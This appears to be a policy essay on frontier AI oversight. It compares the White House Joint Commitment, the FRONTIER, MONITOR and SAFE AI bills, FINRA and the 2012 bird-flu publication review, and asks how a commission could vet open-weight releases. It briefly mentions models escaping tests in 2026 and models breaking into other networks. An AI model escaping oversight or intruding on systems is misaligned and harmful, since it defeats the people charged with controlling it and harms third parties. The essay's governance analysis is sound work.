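At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as intended) and give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on how well the controls work.

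President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

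A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Outsiders will therefore soon be able to check whether the companies have taken at least that step.

The Commitment's controls suit the incidents of summer 2026, in which companies' models escaped from tests, but they are less suited to decisions about open weights. An auditor could find that a company monitors its internal models very well, and the company could still publish one that is dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. For Meta, which has published frontier-class weights, and Nvidia, which campaigns for others to do so, an audit would be more useful if it also examined the worst-case tests and the reasons for each release.

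### Private verifiers licensed by the government

The main idea of the FRONTIER Act is that audits would have more force if the government decided who could carry them out. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 as a successor to GAAIA. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details below come from the July bill.

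The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Developers in every tier have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI spending over the same period | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
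| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate would not have to confirm the appointment. A single cabinet member would therefore have a lot of influence over who judges the largest AI companies.

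To get a licence, a verifier would have to disclose its funding, show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it would use. Its customers would still be the companies it assessed. It could see their unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Supporters see private verifiers as a way to keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that nobody can write perfect, permanent rules, and that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes would work better. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill draws on industry specialists and has the Commerce Department intervene only when a risk is imminent. Americans for Responsible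 Innovation, an advocacy group, insists that the government must have the final authority to set and enforce standards, whoever else contributes.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to make verifiers accountable for outcomes. It requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. But the penalty comes after the mistake, when the weights may already be public.

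A developer can also release a model without a verifier's approval. The verifier assesses whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, but only the Commerce Secretary can stop a model. A provisional emergency order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only after again finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day.

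### How the FRONTIER Act would treat open weights

The July text has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which covers publishing weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company could still begin a staged release with a group of testers.

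The bill also covers models that start closed and become open later. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report. If the training of Meta's Muse Spark exceeded the threshold, Meta would have needed a report with risk assessments under the bill by the day it released the weights of version 1.2. The provision is a clear improvement on the White House review, whose reported exemption for open weights leaves such cases uncertain.

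The definition is somewhat circular, because a weight release counts only if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts. A sensible rule would count every release of a covered closed model's weights, since it removes both the developer's monitoring and its filters.

Other parts of the bill are poorly suited to open-weight models. The report can appear on release day, which leaves outsiders no time to object before people download the model. The tiers depend partly on revenue, and open-weight developers may have little. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, spend it on training and give its model away. If its revenue stayed below $50 million over three years, it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, however dangerous the model was.

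The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although it tells the office to take account of more efficient training, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter as many in two years and would fall outside the law, as Inkling already does by a wide margin.

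The bill addresses the moving baseline more firmly but leaves a gap. Like SB 53, it discounts information only if it is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. But its definition of catastrophic risk refers to weapons assistance that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that assistance from an existing downloadable model is publicly available. If that argument were accepted, each open release would again make the next one easier to justify. Congress could close this gap by repeating the wording about foundation models in the definition.

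For very large developers, the verifier has to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike a pure marginal-risk test, this test gives the benefits some weight, but it can still approve a release that comes too early. In the delay example, the expected loss was 50 units, so the model's benefits would outweigh its risk if people used it for more than five months. Yet without a rival release, the public was better off if the developer tested first. The verifier should therefore also compare immediate release with a staged or delayed one.

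The emergency power is most useful before publication, since an order to the developer doesn't affect copies that other people already have. The bill defines "imminent" risk broadly, as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a foreseeable and material risk can be enough. The Secretary might still hesitate to call a risk imminent when attackers would need months to retrain the model. Courts would probably have to decide whether the definition covers a model that is safe as released but dangerous after fine-tuning.

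### Bills that would require approval or government testing

Congress has considered compulsory tests before. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have had to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

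Two newer bills go further than FRONTIER. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under FRONTIER. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

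The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is the only one of the three current bills with formal support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy says the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" while letting states such as Utah set their own safeguards.

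Government evaluators inside a company would solve the problem of outside tests and reports coming too late to affect a release. An evaluator who had worked with a model for weeks could object while the only copies were still on the company's servers. The government might have enough evaluators to cover the few frontier laboratories, but many more companies publish weights, and it would also need evaluators at any that caught up.

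A regulator might approve a closed model because its developer screens every request. That approval should not carry over if the developer later publishes the weights. MONITOR and SAFE AI would need a provision like FRONTIER's on weight releases to require the developer to return for a second decision.

SAFE AI would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In its comments on the June blueprint for CAISI, the Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms the part that gives the other obligations consequences, and the hardest to turn into a workable standard. Setting that standard is even harder for open-weight models. If a hospital's copy of a model breaks into another network, the cause may be the developer's training, the hospital's fine-tuning, or alterations to the version it downloaded. Developers might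 stop publishing weights if they had to pay in all three cases, but they would have little reason to test what happens after fine-tuning if they never had to pay.

SAFE AI is the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

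Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Leading open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so they could match today's best closed models at hacking about a year before the main safeguards began. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow nearly tenfold (2^(18 ÷ 5.5)) in those 18 months.

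All three current bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER's July version would instead have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called GAAIA the best federal framework yet proposed but argued that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Representative Ro Khanna has also proposed a new federal agency. A separate agency would be further removed from the Commerce Department's job of promoting American business, but it would have to recruit the kind of testers that CAISI already employs.

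None of these bills is close to becoming law. Duball reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

### Thresholds for tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, proposed in 2026 that government testing institutes set thresholds for tiered release. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the more restricted its release would be. This would give regulators options between approving open weights and banning a model.

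Staged approval suits open weights better than a single yes-or-no decision. A regulator that can only approve or refuse will be reluctant to block a useful model, and a developer will fight hard against a refusal. If the regulator can instead allow a monitored service now and reconsider the release of the weights in six months, the public gets most of the benefit and the developer still earns money. The regulator also learns how people use the model, though careful attackers may wait for the weights.

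The institutes would have to use uncertain test results to place models in sharply divided tiers. If the boundary between open weights and a monitored service were a 10% success rate in simulated network attacks, Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts would be too little evidence to place it on either side. The standard would need a rule for uncertain cases, such as more testing or temporary placement in the stricter tier. Most countries would also need legislation to give their governments the power to enforce the tiers.

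### How the designs compare

In these tables, "unspecified" means that the planners have not publicly settled a point. A dash means that summaries of the plan don't cover it.

| Design | Who appoints or runs it | Who pays | Models covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford review board | The research community | — | Models that developers offer to researchers |
| Government thresholds for tiered release | Government testing institutes | — | — |
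| Expanded CAISI, as in the June draft | Director appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Congress, at least in part | — |
| Hassabis's standards body | Independent experts under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Frontier models |
| Treasury's FINRA-style regulator | Unspecified, but answers to the SEC | Unspecified | Leading models |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | Probably industry | Frontier models |
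| Joint Commitment audits | Auditors whom each company hires | Probably each company | Models from the six signatories |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An Under Secretary, who licenses verifiers | Developers hire the verifiers | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator | — | Advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | A Commerce Department regulator | — | Frontier models |

The powers differ more than the membership does:

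| Design | What it can demand | Can it stop a release? | Does it reach open weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford review board | Research plans from applicants | No, it only recommends | Only access for researchers |
| Government thresholds for tiered release | Tests against the thresholds | Yes, if governments enforce the tiers | Yes |
| Expanded CAISI without a veto | Cooperation, by agreement | No | Yes, for testing |
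| Hassabis's standards body | Models up to 30 days before release | Not at first; later a condition of US deployment | — |
| Treasury's FINRA-style regulator | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Tests and incident reports | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Joint Commitment audits | Audits and internal controls, voluntarily | No | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reports, frameworks, audits and access to records | Only by emergency order | Yes, including later release of a closed model's weights |
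| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Yes | Depends on what counts as a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before deployment and compliance with federal standards | Yes | Depends on what counts as deployment |

FRONTIER has the most precise wording on open weights but gives the government only an emergency power to stop a release. MONITOR and SAFE AI have the stronger power. A bill could combine FRONTIER's wording with that power by requiring a regulator's decision before a developer first publishes the weights of a model above some level of danger. The regulator would have a deadline, and the developer would have a right of appeal. The bill could then require only reports and audits for closed services and weaker open models.

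## What comparable bodies show about design

Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury's plan both borrow from FINRA, so its record is an obvious place to look for problems. But FINRA mostly polices firms with continuing operations, and it doesn't decide whether someone may publish something that can't be recalled. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) faced that problem in 2011 and 2012, when it advised on two bird-flu papers. The records of the two bodies bear on how independent a release commission should be, where it could find experts, how much power it needs and how long it can take.

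### How FINRA is set up

FINRA is a private non-profit body, but membership is effectively compulsory for American brokerage firms, so they can't avoid its rules by declining to join. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Securities Regulation* (2024) that FINRA oversees every securities broker-dealer that does business with the public. That covers about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

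Members also pay for most of FINRA's work. Regulatory fees made up 60% of its $1.66 billion in operating revenue in 2025, and the rest came from contracts with other regulators and charges for particular services. According to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026), one of the main fees depends on a firm's revenue, with an annual minimum of $1,200.

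The SEC supervises FINRA closely. FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC, which publishes the filing for comment, and SEC staff approve or reject FINRA's proposed rules. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and GAO reviews those inspections every three years. An AI body that companies set up on their own would have no agency supervising it and no auditor reviewing that supervision.

FINRA reserves 11 of its 22 board seats for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for its chief executive. The public governors outnumber the industry ones but hold only half the seats. If the two groups voted as blocs, the chief executive could give the public side a 12–10 win or produce an 11–11 tie.

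A public governor must have no material business relationship with a brokerage, but may have worked for one in the past. The current 11 include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Two others used to run the SEC division that oversees trading. The board appoints the public governors from candidates that its own nominating committee proposes.

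Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from public priorities. The members' careers don't prove that this has happened at FINRA. People who have worked in finance know where firms hide problems, and may be harder on their former employers than a professor would be. But a board that picks its own public members can drift without anyone breaking a rule. An AI commission could avoid this by having an outside body, such as Congress or a panel of scientific academies, appoint its public members.

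FINRA also divides seven of its industry seats by firm size, with three for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones. Firms in each group elect their own governors. A commission could reserve seats for open-weight developers in the same way.

The comparison between FINRA and an AI commission is weakest on the number of members. FINRA has thousands of member firms, and most could close without much effect on its budget. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so one company might supply a third of a commission's funding.

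### How well FINRA polices its members

FINRA can fine firms, suspend them or expel them, which puts them out of the brokerage business. It can also bar individuals. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 from its annual report:

| Sanction | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
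| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, or about one in a thousand each year. Counts of sanctions can't show whether this is because most firms behave well, because FINRA catches problems early, or because it is lenient.

Research on individual advisers gives some reason for doubt. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but an earlier version of the study found that 44% of these had another job in the industry within a year. The data run from 2005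 to 2015 and can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA. But they show that firms with persistent misconduct survived alongside clean ones in a heavily supervised industry.

Small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports that, by the law firm CSG Law's count, FINRA brought 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than the year before, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. CSG Law also calculated that actions against small firms had risen by over 90% since 2020, but FINRA says the increase was far smaller.

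These numbers are weak evidence at best. CSG Law has a securities enforcement practice, so it gains when small firms worry about FINRA. More than 2,900 firms are small and only about 150 are large, so 103 actions is fewer than four for every hundred small firms. Some of the change may reflect where the misconduct was. But the complaint would be much more serious in AI, because the small members would often compete directly with the large ones.

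Outsiders can't settle the matter from the SEC's inspections either. The SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, covering subjects such as conflicts of interest. GAO examined the files but left the inspectors' findings out of its public report because the SEC considers them sensitive. GAO reported that the SEC met two of its three performance targets for this work, but not what the targets were. The SEC couldn't assess the third because in fiscal 2023 it made no findings serious enough to count.

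The case of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, shows how slow FINRA can be to use its strongest power, expelling a firm. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA filed a complaint in 2019, and a hearing panel found in March 2022 that the firm had misused customers' money. FINRA ordered Alpine to stop. In 2023 it accused the firm of breaking that order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

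A lower court later dismissed Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA, partly because FINRA is subordinate to the SEC. A private AI body with similar powers would probably need a government agency above it for the same reason, and that agency would have to act quickly. A slow case against a brokerage is bad for its customers, but FINRA can still order the firm to pay them back. In 2025 it ordered $17.1 million in restitution across all its cases. If an agency took five years to rule on published weights, its decision would come too late to stop them from spreading.

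### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

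The government asked NSABB, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the H5N1 papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced this advice on 20 December and described it as non-binding. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the journals held the papers back anyway.

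The editors would consider leaving out the details only if researchers and health officials who needed them could get them some other way. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the government was still looking for a secure way to share them when the board met again at the end of March, so the middle option the board had recommended wasn't yet available.

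By then the authors had revised their papers, and one had explained that his airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the windpipe or nose. The board heard new evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. On 30 March it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 for publication of Fouchier's after some corrections.

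NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split. The majority thought the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be about as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would immediately help someone misuse the work. They doubted that surveillance systems could use the data soon.

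The board's 18 experts read the same manuscript and disagreed about what it would enable. The board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". More testing can narrow disagreements about an AI model, but some will remain, and the outcome will then depend on the voting rule. Twelve of the 18 experts, exactly two thirds, voted to publish Fouchier's paper. If approval had required three quarters, the six dissenters would have blocked it.

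A high voting threshold for approving releases gives a minority a veto, though it seems attractive because nobody can reverse a release. On a commission of nine that needed seven votes, any three members could block a release, which is dangerous if they include the developer's competitors.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted to publish one of the papers, criticised the process behind the reversal in a letter to NIH, according to The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*. Some of the evidence was secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it justified the reversal. The board did publish both the majority's and the minority's reasons, which is more than most AI developers have done for their own release decisions.

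According to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*, NIH's director announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the new advice. This was 122 days after NIH announced the first recommendation.

### Where the biology comparison holds

NSABB had no power to forbid publication, but journals and researchers followed its advice for three months because the journals were willing to wait and the researchers depended partly on public money. AI developers that publish weights on a download site decide for themselves when to release them, and most have private investors, so advice alone would influence them less.

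Weights can also help an attacker more than a paper can. Someone who misused Fouchier's methods would have needed a laboratory and a lot of skill, but a model can do some of the skilled work itself, particularly in hacking. Models are also harder to assess, because a reader can judge a manuscript by studying it, while testers have to retrain a model and run it many times to find out what it can do.

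Limited access is easier to arrange in AI than in biology. The government couldn't find a way to share the flu data with only the right people, but AI developers already know how to offer monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted researchers. A commission that is unsure about a model could choose one of these options instead of having to approve or reject an open release.

After the vote, the board listed four attributes that might justify restricting a paper. They adapt fairly well to models:

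| NSABB's attribute, in short | A possible version for open weights |
| --- | --- |
| The research makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, with a risk of substantial harm | After retraining, the model gives substantial help with an attack that could do very serious damage |
| The harm could come soon | Attackers could use that help with equipment they can get now |
| Countermeasures are missing, limited or vulnerable | Defenders couldn't install fixes or distribute vaccines in time |
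| Misuse needs little extra information and only accessible skills and materials | The attacker described in the tests could manage the remaining steps |

NSABB left open whether a study had to meet all four before restrictions were appropriate, and thought that one very serious attribute might be decisive. It also suggested delaying the release of a finding until countermeasures were widely available. This resembles Thinking Machines' plan for staged release, in which defenders get a model before the public gets its weights. A panel using the list would have to say which part of the case it found weak, but it would still need judgment, since people can disagree about words such as "substantial" and "soon".

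NSABB also advised looking for problems early in a project, rather than when a manuscript is ready to publish. This applies directly to AI. A refusal is disruptive for everyone once a developer has trained a model, announced it and promised the weights to customers, so a commission should hear about the model while the developer is still training it.

A related NIH panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, considered how laboratories should handle these viruses. Flu researchers had voluntarily paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, much as biologists had paused some genetic engineering in the 1970s until they had safety guidelines. About a year later, 40 leading researchers declared the pause over. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that the committee recommended tougher precautions the next day. The rules on publishing had loosened while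 the advice on laboratory safety became stricter, and both changes were reasonable. An AI commission might similarly allow the release of a model's weights while asking for stricter safeguards on services that let people use the model with laboratory equipment.

### When closed-model companies judge open ones

A commission that relied on industry money and experts would have a conflict of interest that FINRA mostly avoids. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The danger then was that an issuer would get a generous rating for its own product. If closed-model companies paid for reviews of open models, they could also benefit from a harsh rating of another developer's model.

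To illustrate the incentive, suppose a company earns $500 million a month from its closed model and would lose 5% of that once a similar open model became available. Each month the open model is delayed would save the company $25 million. If the company pays the commission $20 million a year, delaying one competitor by a month would more than cover the fee.

The bias could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. Engineers who have spent years running a closed service are used to safeguards that sit on a server, so they would know a great deal about detecting suspicious accounts and perhaps less about keeping dangerous knowledge out of weights. They might ask an open-weight developer for the evidence they themselves know how to produce, and conclude that it was missing.

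Closed-model companies, however, would have to submit their own models too, so they would have little reason to support slow or unreasonable rules that applied to everyone. Rules that place no burden on closed developers would need closer scrutiny. Giving open-weight developers seats would add members with a reason to object, but those developers gain from lenient decisions, so they wouldn't represent the public.

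Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that the groups asking the White House to publish its review framework think secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else guessing at the requirements. A large company that has seen the rules can design its tests around them months ahead, while a small one that hasn't may learn what the reviewers wanted only after failing.

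There are several replies to the worry about capture, and they work best together.

The commission could have a majority of outsiders, which FINRA's board doesn't quite have. People employed by a developer's direct competitors should also stay out of decisions on that developer's models. This rule would be awkward in a small industry, but it would take few resources and be easy to check.

The body could publish its standards, along with its reasons for each decision and any dissent, as NSABB did in 2012. Some tests would have to stay secret, but the thresholds usually wouldn't.

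The commission could charge fees in proportion to revenue. Suppose it carries out 20 reviews a year at $5 million each, and the companies it covers have combined annual revenue of $100 billion. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would cover the $100 million budget. A developer with revenue of $50 million would pay $50,000 instead of $5 million for its review, but a company with revenue of $40 billion would supply 40% of the budget. That company would have a lot of influence if it could leave whenever it disliked a decision, so revenue-based fees work much better when membership is compulsory.

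Finally, developers could appeal. The Alpine case went through a hearing panel, an internal appeals council, the SEC and several courts, a process far too slow for a model release. A small appeals panel could rule within days on whether the commission had followed its own standard. Developers will appeal refusals, but nobody has a commercial reason to appeal a mistaken approval. Letting two or three dissenting reviewers require a second review before publication would partly correct this.

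### Experts without a vote

Strict independence rules can leave a commission without people who understand the models. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them. She also objects that a review designed jointly with those companies wouldn't be independent. Both points seem right, so a commission may struggle to be both expert and independent.

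In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose safeguards for private auditors that would also suit a commission's staff. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between a developer and an auditing job, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. A separate non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Some of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from a larger market for audits, although several of the rules would restrict their own organisations.

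If people had to wait two years after leaving a frontier developer before joining the commission's staff, its newest recruits from those companies would have gained their experience on models that are now badly out of date. The rule makes more sense for the people who vote than for the people who run tests. A tester who recently left OpenAI could instead work on models from any developer except OpenAI and its closest rivals.

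NSABB had a simpler way to use experts with conflicts of interest. It questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka at length, and what one of them said about the virus was important to the outcome, but neither had a vote. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to correct an auditor's factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Good staff are also expensive. FINRA spends roughly $1.7 billion a year, about two thirds of it on pay and benefits. A commission would need far less because it would review a few dozen models instead of supervising 630,000 people. But it would have to compete for each specialist with some of the highest-paying employers in the world.

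### A hypothetical release from notice to decision

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, wants to publish the weights of a model about four months behind the best closed ones. A commission with nine voting members, five of them from outside the industry, has 30 days to review the release. Its published standard requires that an open-weight model would probably succeed in fewer than 10% of attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, even after hostile retraining.

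| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 60 days before submission | Alder gives notice, says how it plans to release the model and describes its own tests. The commission chooses testers, and a member who works for a rival steps aside. |
| Day 0 | Alder hands over the weights and its worst-case test results. |
| Days 1–14 | One team retrains the model to be better at biology and hacking. Another repeats a sample of Alder's tests. |
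| Days 15–18 | Alder reads the draft findings and corrects factual errors. |
| Days 19–22 | Security and health agencies say how well they could cope with the abilities the testers found. |
| Days 23–25 | The members question Alder and the testers, vote, and publish their reasons. |
| Days 26–30 | Alder or the dissenting members can ask for a quick appeal. |

The tests in biology find nothing alarming. In the hacking test, the retrained model completes the simulated attack in two of 30 attempts. Its measured success rate of 6.7% is under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 22%.

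If each of the 30 attempts lasts 12 hours and the commission can run ten at once, they will take a day and a half. Retraining the model properly takes most of the two weeks, so this is the step a rushed commission would be tempted to shorten. Two weeks is also too short for a trial of how much the model helps novices in a laboratory. Alder would have to run that trial earlier, under the commission's supervision, or the panel would decide without it.

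The members could refuse the release, since Alder hasn't shown that its model is below the limit. They could allow it, since the measured rate is below the limit. Or they could let Alder offer the model as a monitored service from day 30, give security teams early access, and order more attempts before a second decision on day 90. The last option is probably the best, because most customers could use the model almost at once and defenders would get two months to prepare.

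A hospital that needs to run the model on its own computers would still wait three months from submission, and Alder might lose customers who don't trust a hosted service. If another developer published an equally capable model on day 45, Alder could reasonably ask for an earlier decision. The commission would have to say in advance whether such a release could justify exceeding its fixed limit.

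The standard also needs to specify what happens if the commission misses its deadline. Automatic approval would let the hardest cases through when the commission is understaffed, while automatic refusal would let it block a model without ever giving a reason. One compromise would be to allow the monitored service automatically after 30 days but require a decision on the weights. The commission could extend the deadline for that decision once, for a short period, but would have to publish its reasons.

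### How long a review can take

UK AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. Thirty days is a quarter of a four-month gap and about a seventh of a seven-month gap. The gap can be smaller in other areas. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published its weights.

| Gap before the review | A 30-day review as a share of the gap | A 122-day review as a share of the gap |
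| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 days | 47% | 191% |
| Four months | 25% | 100% |
| Seven months | 14% | 57% |

The last column uses the time from NIH's announcement of the first bird-flu advice to the government's final position. If a commission took as long, Alder's model would be eight months behind instead of four by the time anyone could download it. NSABB already had written guidance for weighing the risks and benefits of publication, but it had never recommended withholding parts of a paper. A commission might be faster once it had settled a few cases, but its first difficult models would also be new to it.

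If only open models must go through a 30-day review before release, a four-month gap between public closed and open models becomes five. If closed models are reviewed for 30 days too, all releases move back by a month and the gap stays the same. Developers could also use some of the 30 days for work they would do anyway, such as preparing documentation and helping hosting companies get the model running.

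Queues could easily do more harm than the official time limit. Suppose five developers submit models on the same day and the commission can review only two at a time. The first two get an answer after 30 days, the next two after 60 and the last after 90, for an average of 54 days. If the commission reviewed large companies first, perhaps because their applications were tidier, its smallest members would wait longest. Taking applications in the order of the early notices would be fairer, provided developers couldn't reserve a place for a model they had barely begun to train.

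New versions create a similar problem. Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small 98 days after releasing the weights of its predecessor, so a full 30-day review of each version would take up almost a third of that interval. A commission could give minor updates a shorter check, but it would have to test each new version's abilities to decide whether the update is minor, since a name like Inkling 2 Small can make a big improvement look routine.

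## Whether a commission's decisions could be enforced

A review is worth the delay only if people follow its decision. The decisions a commission could enforce depend mainly on where the model's weights are when it decides. The entries below assume that a law gives the commission, or an agency above it, enforcement powers, which several of the proposed bodies would lack.

| Situation | What a commission could do | What it couldn't do |
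| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic developer, before release | Forbid or postpone publication, seek fines, go to court | Guarantee that nobody steals or leaks the weights |
| Weights already public | Order hosting sites and cloud companies to drop the model, and warn defenders | Delete private copies |
| Foreign developer | Restrict the model in its own market, offer access in return for testing, ask the other government to act | Order the developer to wait |

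### The developer

A domestic developer that hasn't yet published its model's weights is the easiest to control. It has offices, bank accounts and managers who could face penalties, and nobody else has the weights. But the penalty has to be large enough to make disobedience unprofitable. If publishing would bring a start-up $200 million in new investment, and the government would have an 80% chance of winning a penalty in court, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.8 = $250 million.

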